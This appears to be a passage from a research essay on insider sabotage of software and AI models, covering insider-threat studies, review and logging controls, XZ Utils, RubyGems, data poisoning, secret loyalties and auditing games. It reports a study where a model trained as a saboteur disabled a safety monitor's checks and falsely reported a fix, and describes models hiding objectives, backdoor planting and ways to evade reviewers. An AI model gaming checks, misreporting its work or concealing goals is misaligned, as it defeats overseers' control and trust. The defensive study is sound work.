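Moore and colleagues reported that 97% of the insiders in the 30 cases had drawn attention for worrying behaviour before they attacked, and that organisations often ignored such signs. Other writers have repeated the figure, but it deserves some caution because Moore and colleagues chose cases with enough information on file, and a history of trouble at work adds to a personnel file. For the full set of 49 cases, the figure was 80%. The claim that organisations often ignored the signs is also hard to reconcile with the original study, in which the insider faced consequences for the behaviour in 74% of the cases where somebody had noticed it. In some cases, the employer's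 reaction may have provoked the attack.

The list of worrying behaviours is also broad, ranging from drug use and violence to lateness, mood swings, poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code.

Moore and colleagues wrote that nobody could generalise from such case comparisons "with any degree of confidence". They recommended that managers make clear what employees can expect, offer counselling and consider carefully before punishing. This advice is sensible but rests on expert opinion, because the files rarely showed whether any countermeasure worked.

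By 2012, CERT had collected more than 700 cases of sabotage, fraud, theft and espionage, each with a guilty verdict in an American court, according to its *Insider Threat Database Structure*. By 2021 it had over 3,000, according to the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). The most common method of sabotage in the newer figures is changing critical data (135 incidents), ahead of deleting it (91). Inserting malicious code, the method closest to tampering with a shared tool, accounts for 42.

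Across all types of incident, the most common recorded source of stress is still job loss (375 incidents), followed by resignation (245). But the collection lists only 57 insiders as disgruntled, probably in part because it also covers theft and fraud, which people commit for money rather than out of anger. This larger collection still omits undetected cases, since it includes only insiders whom a court has convicted or found liable.

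No study since then seems to have settled the matter. In August 2026 MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the American government, listed as "coming soon" an insider-threat framework based on real industry cases and defensible thresholds for judging who is a risk. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026) says that more insiders are harming their organisations, some deliberately, some under the influence of others and some unwittingly. Part of any increase may be due to organisations getting better at noticing the harm.

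### Failures in high-security organisations

Organisations that guard nuclear material, secrets or heads of government screen their staff much more carefully than most companies do. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew ten lessons from cases where such organisations failed anyway. They chose only failures, so the collection can't show how often screening works, but it does show that several comforting assumptions are false.

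The first mistaken assumption is that disloyalty happens only in other organizations. In 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. That October, two of the guards killed her, one of whom had been her favourite. She disastrously misjudged the two men, but her principle was not foolish, since nearly all the people excluded by such a rule would have been loyal.

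Serious warnings may also go unreported because nobody gains by passing them on. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His written evaluations were all positive. Removing him would have required a long, tedious procedure, the army was short of officers with his training, and he was about to transfer to another base. Officers used the phrase "packaged for export" for a bad colleague who was given good reviews so that somebody else would take him.

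Insiders can also monitor efforts to detect them. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI's counterintelligence branch, searched the bureau's database for his name to check whether he was under investigation.

Bunn and Sagan's point about conspiracies is the most relevant to factions. In one database of insider crimes, about 10% involved several insiders working together. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. A group is harder to stop than a lone insider because its members can vouch for one another and may include the people who check for tampering.

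Bunn and Sagan also criticise the habit of looking only for malice. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania to show that it needed better security, hoping for a reward. If the allegation is true, he endangered a safety system to improve it, and screening for enemies of the plant would not have found him.

### The anthrax letters

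Their most dramatic example of a misguided insider is the anthrax attack of 2001. Somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

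Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Ivins, whose job was to protect the public from anthrax. They say his main motive was to revive national interest in the danger of anthrax, and that he also hoped to earn patent fees, gain professional standing and impress a woman he worked with. They doubt that he meant to kill, because he could have killed many more people if he had tried.

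The account depends on Ivins's guilt, which remains unproven. The FBI matched genetic features of the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins kept, though other people also had access to material from it. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed this work and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. That doesn't clear Ivins, since investigators also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual late nights in the laboratory before the mailings. But because his guilt is uncertain, the case is weak evidence for any theory about motives.

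### Injustice and the feeling of betrayal

In *Sabotage in the Workplace* (2002), Maureen Ambrose, Mark Seabright and Marshall Schminke analysed more than a hundred first-person accounts of sabotage that workers had given for a book of interviews. They found that injustice was the most common motive, ahead of others such as boredom, frustration and a feeling of powerlessness.

They distinguished three kinds of injustice. *Distributive* injustice concerns what people get, such as pay or equipment. *Procedural* injustice concerns how the organisation makes decisions, and *interactional* injustice concerns how managers treat people personally. Workers who complained of personal mistreatment more often wanted to retaliate, while those who felt short-changed more often tried to even things up, for instance by taking something. People who had suffered more kinds of injustice committed more serious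 sabotage. The grievance over resource allocation that ByteDance attributed to its intern would be distributive.

If this is right, an employer that can't give people what they want may still reduce the danger by deciding fairly and treating them decently. Gardner and colleagues similarly report that insiders misbehave less where employees feel the organisation supports them. But the causation may partly run the other way, because organisations give less support to people who already misbehave. Ambrose and colleagues' accounts also came from saboteurs who were willing to tell their stories, and people explaining their own sabotage have a strong reason to blame their bosses.

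A faction's grievance is usually less personal. Its members may have good pay and polite managers and still believe that the project has abandoned its purpose. The closest research is on schism, the splitting of a group. In *When Consensus Fails* (1998), Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher studied the 1991 break-up of the Italian Communist Party. The majority turned it into the Democratic Party of the Left, and a minority left to found a new communist party. In *Contested Identities and Schisms in Groups* (2000) and related work, Sani and Reicher then studied opponents of the Church of England's 1992 decision to ordain women as priests.

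In both cases, the two sides disagreed about the group's identity as well as the policy. Supporters saw the change as consistent with what the group had always stood for, or even as a better expression of it. Opponents thought it destroyed the group's identity, so that the organisation they had joined no longer existed. It is much harder to compromise over a group's identity than over a budget. In later work on the Church of England, Sani and John Todman found that opponents were less inclined to leave if they felt they could still voice dissent and be heard.

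This resembles Hirschman's account of voice and exit, and it fits the OpenAI researchers who left to found Anthropic. It may also explain why a faction would see its secret change as a repair.

But Sani and his colleagues studied people who argued, left or thought about leaving, not people who stayed and committed sabotage. Their work on the Church has an advantage over the CERT studies because it compares members of the same organisation who were more and less inclined to leave. It still can't show whether feeling unheard leads anyone to commit sabotage.

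### Why a good warning sign still picks out the wrong people

Managers cannot use the research on caught saboteurs to estimate how likely an employee with a given warning sign is to commit sabotage. Keeney and colleagues found that most of the saboteurs they studied had suffered a setback at work, but to turn this into a prediction, they would also need to know how many harmless employees had suffered one. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, and almost none of those people attack their old employer's computers.

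Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that an organisation has 10,000 staff and one of them is a saboteur. A warning sign appears in 80% of saboteurs (its *sensitivity*) and in 5% of everyone else (its *false positive* rate). The expected numbers are:

saboteurs flagged: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8

innocent people flagged: 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The chance that a flagged person is the saboteur is therefore 0.8 ÷ 500.8, or about one in 626. The sign is useful because it raises the chance sixteenfold from one in 10,000, but anyone who treats a flagged colleague as guilty will almost certainly be wrong. There is also a 20% chance that the saboteur wasn't flagged.

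The 5% false positive rate is generous. The 80% detection rate happens to match the share of insiders in Keeney and colleagues' study whose behaviour had worried someone, but the study had no comparison group from which to calculate a false positive rate. Signs such as lateness, quarrels and poor work are common. If 40% of ordinary employees had shown at least one of them, the organisation would flag about 4,000 innocent people. Each person flagged would have about a one in 5,000 chance of being the saboteur, only twice the chance for somebody picked at random.

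Combining warning signs helps if they are independent. With two independent signs, each as good as the one in the first example, only about 25 innocent people would show both, and anyone showing both would have about a one in 40 chance of being the saboteur. However, requiring both signs would raise the chance of missing the saboteur from 20% to 36%. In practice, the second sign would help less than this because the signs are unlikely to be independent. Someone who is miserable at work tends to be late, quarrelsome and unproductive all at once.

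The response to a flag can also do harm. In Moore and colleagues' model, punishment makes some people more resentful. If an organisation treated all 500 innocent people in the first example as suspects, and one of them became a saboteur because of it, the organisation would have created more saboteurs than the 0.8 it could expect to find. The danger is greater on a project where staff are supposed to argue about safety, because managers can easily mistake people who openly criticise them for disgruntled employees.

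*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review drawing on 35 years of research, concludes that researchers understand some types of insider threat better than they did but that significant gaps remain. Research on sabotage still lacks a study that follows a large workforce over time and counts the warning signs among people who never do any harm. Without such a study, a warning sign may justify a conversation or a closer look at someone's recent changes to a critical system, but it's far too weak to justify an accusation.

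## Controls on who may change a shared tool

Because warning signs are so poor at identifying saboteurs, it makes sense to limit what any one person can do to an important system, however trustworthy they seem. These limits work regardless of motive, so they also catch honest mistakes. Most come from software engineering, and each protects a different stage of a change.

### From a proposed change to a release

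Under *two-person approval*, the system holds back an engineer's change until somebody else has read and approved it. The system should enforce this automatically, because people in a hurry will skip a voluntary rule. It should also cancel the approval if the author edits the change afterwards. Squires and Miller each published their changes alone. A reviewer would almost certainly have noticed the endless loop in colors. Miller's code was better disguised, but a reviewer might have asked why a library for exchanging data checked which country a computer was in.

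Approval offers little protection if the reviewer doesn't understand the change, as when NIST's staff left the mathematics of Dual EC to the NSA. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that AI companies plant malicious samples in their training data to see whether their filters catch them. A company could similarly test its reviewers by planting bad changes.

*Separation of duties* gives different people the jobs of writing a change, approving it, building the finished product and releasing it. It also keeps the people who run a system away from the backups and records that could undo or expose their actions. The administrator who destroyed a defence manufacturer's software had first obtained the only backup tapes. If someone else had kept them, the company could probably have recovered. Small projects often have too few people to divide the work this way, and doing so has drawbacks in large projects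 too. Banerjee and Aarne warn that splitting the filtering of training data among several teams slows the work and leaves only a few people who understand the whole process.

A *tamper-evident log* records who changed what, when and with whose approval, in a form that reveals later editing. It relies on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can find another file that has the same one. Each entry in the log incorporates the hash of the entry before it. If H is the method of calculation, then:

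h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Rewriting entry 2 changes h₂, and therefore h₃ and every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so someone the administrator doesn't control must keep a copy of a recent hash. The log makes it hard for the culprit, or the culprit's employer, to lie later about a bad change, though it doesn't prevent the change itself. Banerjee and Aarne want such records for an AI model to include who approved its release, what tests it went through and how it was supposed to behave.

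A *signed release* carries a digital signature that the publisher makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. If someone without the secret key replaces the file on a download site, the signature won't match. But a signature shows only that someone with the key approved the file, so it doesn't protect against a saboteur who holds the key. Requiring signatures from two key holders would stop a saboteur who acts alone.

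*Reproducible builds* guard against tampering during the conversion of human-readable source code into the program that computers run. Someone who controls the conversion can add code that is not in the source. To prevent this, programmers remove accidental differences between builds, such as time stamps, so that the same source always produces an identical file. Independent parties then rebuild the software on their own machines and compare hashes. A saboteur must either corrupt every builder or put the change in the source, where reviewers can see it.

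AI companies can't yet verify a model by retraining it and comparing the results, because repeating a training run doesn't reliably give the same result. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into repeatable training that auditors could check. A finished model is much easier to protect, because a company can regularly compare the hash of the model serving customers with that of the version it approved. This would reveal that someone had swapped in another model, but not that someone had made a change during training. It would also miss an altered system prompt, like Grok's, unless the company hashed the prompt too.

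With *staged release*, a new version goes to a small group of users first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. *Quick reversal* means keeping the previous version ready to restore. Both limit the damage from a change that has passed every earlier check. gem.coop, a server for packages in the Ruby programming language, has an optional "cooldown" that hides each new version for 48 hours. That delay would have protected users from the broken version of colors and the destructive versions of node-ipc, which were all gone within two days. However, somebody has to examine the new version during the delay, and the delay also holds up urgent security fixes.

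### Why a faction is harder to stop

Two-person approval is weaker against a faction than against a lone saboteur, because the second person may be part of the plot. Suppose that 3 of a company's 30 engineers are colluding and one of them proposes a change. If the system picks one reviewer at random from the other 29, the chance that the reviewer is a colluder is 2/29, or about 7%. If it picks two, the chance that both are colluders is 2/29 × 1/28, or about 0.25%.

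These odds depend on the number of people who could review the change. Few engineers understand any given part of a large system. If only six know the part in question, and the colluders are three of them, random choice gives much less protection:

| How the system chooses reviewers | Chance that all of them are colluders |
|---|---|
| One at random from 29 colleagues | 7% |
| Two at random from 29 colleagues | 0.25% |
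| One at random from the five others who know the code | 40% |
| Two at random from the same five | 10% |
| The author chooses one or two | 100% |

Approval offers no protection against the faction if authors choose their own reviewers, as they do in many teams. Random assignment also fails if an author can withdraw a change and resubmit it until a colluder is assigned to review it. If two of the author's 29 colleagues are colluders, ten attempts with one random reviewer each give about a 51% chance of getting a colluder at least once. A resubmitted change should therefore go back to the same reviewer.

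These figures include only reviewers who knowingly approve a bad change. If honest reviewers miss a well-disguised change half the time, a lone saboteur gets past one random reviewer 50% of the time and the three colluders 53%. If honest reviewers miss one such change in ten, the figures are 10% and 16%. A company with careless reviewers would gain more from improving its reviews than from guarding against collusion.

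Colluders can defeat separation of duties by applying for the separate jobs, so that one writes changes, another reviews them and a third publishes releases. Checks by outsiders, such as independently rebuilding releases, are harder to defeat because the faction has no say over who does them.

Senior managers may not need accomplices. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They also worry about junior engineers working directly on training, who have access to the data and weights but attract less attention than executives.

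### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan earned the project's trust over about two years and gained the right to publish its releases. In early 2024 two releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor that threatened computers running SSH, the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely. It is not publicly known who was behind the name, or whether it was one person or several.

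Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor by chance after noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processing power and that a testing tool was reporting errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He first suspected the version of XZ distributed by Debian, a Linux system, but found that the problem came from the XZ project itself. Delalande (2024), posting on the same mailing list as Freund, quoted his view that the contributor was more likely to be directly involved than to have been hacked, because the contributor had discussed supposed "fixes" on several lists. Delalande wanted extra scrutiny of recent proposals involving the same person for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

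Two-person approval would have helped XZ only with a second person who had time to read the contributor's work closely, and the project depended on very few volunteers. Part of the backdoor was also present only in the release files, so even a diligent reviewer of the public source would have missed that part.

Signing gave no protection. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund, observed that the malicious contributor clearly had the signing key and could easily have altered older releases too. This made it harder to revert, because anyone going back to a version before 5.6.0 needed a copy the contributor could not have replaced.

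An ordinary reproducible build might also have failed to catch the XZ backdoor. XZ's release files were packages of source code, so everyone who built from the same package would have produced the same backdoored program. It would have been more useful to check the packages against the public source. If the project had generated its packages automatically from that source, outsiders could have generated their own and found that the released ones differed. The comparison would have needed preparation, since such packages often contain extra files for harmless reasons.

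Staged release helped the most. Freund was using Debian's development version, which receives new software well before the stable version that most users rely on, and he found the backdoor before it reached the stable version. A 48-hour cooldown would not have helped, because 5.6.0 had been out for about five weeks when he found it. The long trial period was not enough by itself either, because Freund might never have looked for the backdoor if it had not slowed down logins.

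### The RubyGems dispute

In September 2025, the Ruby community tried something like the policy that XZ seems to support, taking access away from anyone whom a project doesn't fully trust, and the results were damaging. RubyGems and Bundler are tools for installing Ruby libraries, which the website RubyGems.org distributes. A non-profit called Ruby Central ran the site and paid some of the tools' maintainers, though much of their work was voluntary. The code for the tools and the controls for the site were in the same GitHub organisation, a shared account, so people with enough rights there could change both.

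*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) is the most detailed account from Ruby Central's side. Schneems joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the events and reconstructed them from interviews and access logs. In August 2025 Samuel Giddins, a security engineer, was leaving Ruby Central. André Arko, the tools' lead maintainer, had resigned as an adviser but still took paid on-call shifts. The two were building a new tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central wanted to end their access to the site, but its open-source director, Marty Haught, didn't have the rights to do it, and nobody had written a procedure for removing people.

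On 10 September another maintainer, acting for Ruby Central, made Haught an administrator and reduced the rights of Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde. Ruby Central had these rights restored within a week, and Emde drafted rules on who should hold them. But on 18 September Ruby Central's board decided to remove Arko and Giddins. Haught, who didn't understand how GitHub's settings worked, expelled four people from the GitHub organisation, including David Rodríguez, the leading contributor to Bundler, whom Ruby Central had meant to keep. Haught apologised, but the maintainers no longer trusted him. One of them, Ellen Dash, publicly called the affair a "hostile takeover". Six maintainers left in all.

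Ruby Central had real reasons for concern. Its *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) cited a duty to protect the software that Ruby programmers depend on. According to schneems, Ruby Central removed fifteen people from teams with special access, and fourteen of them had not contributed since 2022 or earlier. Two had never contributed. Each neglected account is another one an attacker could take over. Ruby Central also objected to a proposal in which Arko would have covered on-call shifts in return for the site's access logs, which contained personal information. Arko says he wanted only data about companies.

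The maintainers replied that the tools had never belonged to Ruby Central. In an independent account, *The RubyGems.org takeover*, Brockmeier (2025) found no sign that the maintainers had agreed to give Ruby Central control. Some suspected that Shopify, a major sponsor, had demanded Arko's removal, but this remains unproven. A board member wrote that Ruby Central faced a deadline to tighten control or lose funding, but the organization denied that any money depended on its actions. A former Shopify employee said two ex-colleagues had assured him that the company made no such threat.

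Arko (2025) told Ruby Central on 30 September that he still had the highest level of access to its cloud account, twelve days after it had supposedly removed him. In *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event*, Ruby Central treated this as a security incident and promised to explain what it had got wrong. According to Brockmeier, it found no evidence that the access had compromised anything.

In October the departed maintainers launched gem.coop, and Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the team behind the language would take over RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central kept the site and introduced new contracts for maintainers and operators. In *Final Word*, heise expected the site to remain the main source of Ruby packages. In July 2026, Arko wrote in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him, that its lawyer had reported him to the FBI, and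 that the organization had lost nine of its ten open-source contributors. Arko is a party to the dispute, but schneems confirms the walkout.

This was a struggle for control rather than sabotage, since nobody has shown that either side changed the software against its purpose. The dispute might have gone better if Ruby Central had first separated the site's controls from the public code, as both sides had suggested in some form. It could then have secured the site without expelling anyone from the tool projects. A colleague's check might also have caught Haught's mistake. schneems recommends that administrators show others a planned access change before making it, and tell the people affected what has changed and why. Driving away experienced maintainers can weaken security, because they are often best able to review a suspicious change.

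### What AI developers promise

AI companies mention insiders in their safety documents, but mostly in general terms. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) collect several examples in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI's framework says safeguards must withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". Anthropic was more candid, saying in a February 2026 risk report that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". The passage Delaney and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind's framework concerns models that undermine human control, not employees.

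The law requires plans more than particular controls. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical on these points. Companies must follow the plans they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, requiring companies that sign it to protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office.

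Delaney and colleagues want companies to report much more about insiders, including roughly how many people have each level of access, whether the company logs every use of an internal model, and which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. Companies would also report the results of tests in which someone plays an insider working with a foreign intelligence service. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending these details to regulators in confidence, because a saboteur could use a published description of the controls to get around them. That is sensible, but the public must then rely on regulators, who need enough expertise to judge what they receive.

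Outsiders can read a company's framework and see whether its reports appear on time, but they usually can't see whether managers override the approval rules or authors choose their own reviewers. This makes xAI's promise of stricter review for Grok's prompts hard to check. NIST made part of its process easier to check by promising to publish comments on its draft standards.

An auditor with access to a company's records could find out more without publishing anything useful to a saboteur. She could pick 50 recent changes to a model's training code at random and check who had approved each one, using a log whose hashes she had copied in advance. If 5% of changes had skipped review, she would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% had skipped it, her chance would be about 5%. The audit would probably expose a company that routinely ignored its own rules, but would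 be unlikely to find a single act of sabotage.

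## Detecting a hidden change in a trained AI model

If sabotage gets past the controls on who may change an AI model, its effects may still be detectable in the finished model. Finding them is much harder than finding a bad line in a software library. Once Snyk had the destructive version of node-ipc, it could point to the code that looked up a computer's country. A model trained to write worse software for Russian users would contain no such line, because the behavior would be spread across many of the model's billions of numbers, which mean nothing individually.

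Software reviewers can compare a new version with the old one and read only the lines that changed. With an AI model, the same comparison shows changes nearly everywhere, because ordinary training slightly shifts most of the model's numbers. Banerjee and Aarne think crude damage is still easy to spot. Setting many of the numbers to zero leaves obvious traces, and scrambling them makes the model's error jump. Engineers would notice the jump because they routinely save copies of a model during training and record how well each one performs. Banerjee and Aarne worry much more about *data poisoning*, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data and the model learns from them as it does from the rest.

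### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne use the narrower term *model sabotage* for attacks that make a model worse at its work. They consider these attacks relatively easy to detect because developers constantly measure performance. That is probably true when a finished model suddenly gets worse, but it is less true of an experiment with no earlier version to compare, which was the problem at ByteDance. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks on training software out of their study, though they consider such attacks quite plausible.

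Three kinds of *model subversion*, in which the model serves the attacker, differ in how hard they are to detect. A political bias is the easiest to find because it affects many answers and evaluators can keep asking about politics, although they may disagree about what counts as neutral. A backdoor stays dormant until the model encounters a particular phrase or situation, so evaluators see nothing wrong unless they happen to supply that trigger. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would use its own judgment to help its patron in many situations and to avoid getting caught.

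Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers, and insiders as "moderately likely". They base these ratings on judgment rather than a count of cases. The two groups overlap, since states recruit insiders. Insiders have the access and knowledge to succeed, but they risk prosecution. The legal threat is weaker than it looks because, as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether American computer-crime law covers employees who use their authorized access to subvert a model.

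They think executives need particular scrutiny, especially if their company suddenly pulls far ahead of its competitors. An executive could then be tempted to make a very powerful model loyal to himself. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for unaccountable power in companies. Volkswagen is the closest, because its diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test and polluted far more on the road. A model with a backdoor would pass its tests in much the same way.

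*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses *principal* for the actor that a secretly loyal model serves, such as a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, notes that a loyalty counts as a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it intentionally.

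Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties a serious threat partly because governments, customers and journalists can't object to a loyalty they don't know about, as they could if a company wrote it into its published rules for a model. Researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that tests of outputs alone fail to reveal. Kwon and colleagues also mention a case that matches Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. This is weaker evidence, because users could see the searches and xAI said the behavior was unintended.

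Some researchers call the threat of secret loyalties addressable because a secret loyalty has to benefit someone in particular. If a model's aims went wrong by accident, they could be almost anything, but an auditor who suspects a secret loyalty can list possible principals. She could, for example, ask the model for the same advice about two rival companies and check whether it favours one. But if she tested 500 names and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, she would expect about five false alarms even if nobody had tampered with the model. She might also leave the real principal off her list.

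Their research agenda has five parts:

- build test models with planted loyalties, from a fixed response to a narrow trigger to a loyalty that guides the model all the time
- measure how well existing defences catch them
- find out which ways of planting a loyalty would work in practice
- check whether backdoors survive the training that produces safety classifiers
- learn whether auditors can find a loyalty in a finished model and remove it

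Some of this work could help saboteurs as well as defenders, but nobody can measure whether a defence works without testing it on a model that contains a hidden change.

It is doubtful whether anyone could create a sophisticated secret loyalty soon. Banerjee and Aarne themselves think that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme on somebody's behalf, but that this may change in the near future. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents carried out a complicated break-in by themselves, so models' lack of independence is now harder to rely on. However, the agents were not secretly serving anyone, and hiding a lasting loyalty from a model's developers takes different skills from breaking into a company.

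Attackers outside the company can put poisoned text on the internet, but they can't control whether the company collects it, whether a filter removes it or whether the model learns what they intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", and are unsure whether it could produce a sophisticated loyalty. An insider who works on the later stages of training has a much easier task. Most of the data at those stages is private, companies may check it less carefully, and the insider can find out how the filters work.

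### How much poisoned data it takes

In 2025, Anthropic published a study with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor in a model. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase but otherwise work normally. Using 250 poisoned documents reliably planted the backdoor in models of every size, but using 100 did not.

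For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, poisoning the largest model should have taken more than twenty times as many documents as poisoning the smallest, because it had more than twenty times as much training data. The full paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), reports the same pattern for fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after it has processed most of its text.

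The title of Anthropic's announcement, *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, is broader than the evidence supports. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to plant a backdoor that made a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules than one that made it produce nonsense. An attacker would also need the backdoor to survive any later training.

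Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem was getting any chosen document into the training data, not the number of documents. That is reassuring about strangers on the internet, but much less so about employees who assemble the data.

In January 2026 a campaign called Poison Fountain began urging website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. Futurism reported that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies, but the claim comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Register, and no one has independently confirmed it. If it is true, the members are attacking their employers' models through public websites rather than through their access at work, so internal controls would not stop them.

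According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the campaign took inspiration from research showing that data poisoning is practical. Anthropic had acknowledged that its results might encourage people to try data poisoning. The campaign wants to make models worse in general, but the 250 poisoned documents in Anthropic's study affected only what a model did after one phrase. The study gives little reason to think that a small amount of bad text would do more than that.

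### Testing the auditors

An *auditing game* tests whether investigators can find something that other researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. In Anthropic's 2025 game, researchers hid an objective. During training, a program called a *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit about fifty supposed biases in this scoring, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

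*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a replica of the auditing game model built from Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. The researchers left five of the biases out of the training that rewarded the model for exploiting them. The replica exploited those five too, so it had learned a general aim and not just specific habits. They then trained it to hide this aim. An automated interrogator got almost no confessions, even when the researchers told the interrogator what the model was hiding. Two indirect ways of questioning had produced clues in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model, but neither worked on the replica.

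Sheshadri and colleagues had more success examining the model's internal activity. They found one component that became active when the model exploited several quite different biases, and also when it processed the training documents describing them. This is a promising lead, but the component also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew what was hidden in the model, and they say they are unsure whether the component would have helped someone who didn't.

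People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic's thread announcing the work gave only the higher figure. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include a success about 43% of the time, so combining many agents helped surprisingly little. One likely reason is that agents tended to fix on an early guess, and several may have fixed on the same one. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

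The agents did best when they could search the training data and examine the model's internals, which supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that testing outputs is not enough. A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), complicates this view. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI agent up to ten guesses per model. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The rate rose above 50% with the best tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining internals helped less on average, though one raised the success rate from zero to 88% on a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation.

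AuditBench compared ways of questioning a model and ways of looking inside it. It did not test searching the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game, so it doesn't show that auditors can do without access to that data. How often the agent found a planted behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. A real saboteur who knew this would choose a method that made detection harder.

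*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports the experiment closest to the sabotage of a working project. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When a user asked it to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's checks return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of the five models working. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

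Random guessing would get all five models right only once in 32 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, which then disappeared in its averages and summaries. Bowman found that evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts. He also knew that he was looking for saboteurs, and nobody had trained them to hide from an audit. One of them wrote about its "hidden goal" while reasoning through a task. The result is good evidence that Anthropic could catch a careless saboteur, though a careful one might well have passed.

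### Records, filters and independent auditors

Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record where each piece of training data came from, when they collected it and every later change to it. If another AI model generated the data, the record should identify that model. Companies would keep these records in storage that nobody can overwrite. If a model starts behaving badly, investigators who know what behaviour to look for can then search for the examples that caused it and find out who added them, though the records don't reveal poisoned data by themselves. Banerjee and Aarne also call for research into methods that need less storage, because a complete history, with a copy of the model at every training step, would take up too much.

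Filters that remove suspicious documents before training make an outsider's job much harder. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs about 250,000 of them for 250 to get through, though that would still be a tiny share of a very large collection. Filters also flag harmless documents. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million harmless ones. The company can discard them all and lose only about 0.1% of its data, but because only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, it may never learn that somebody attacked it.

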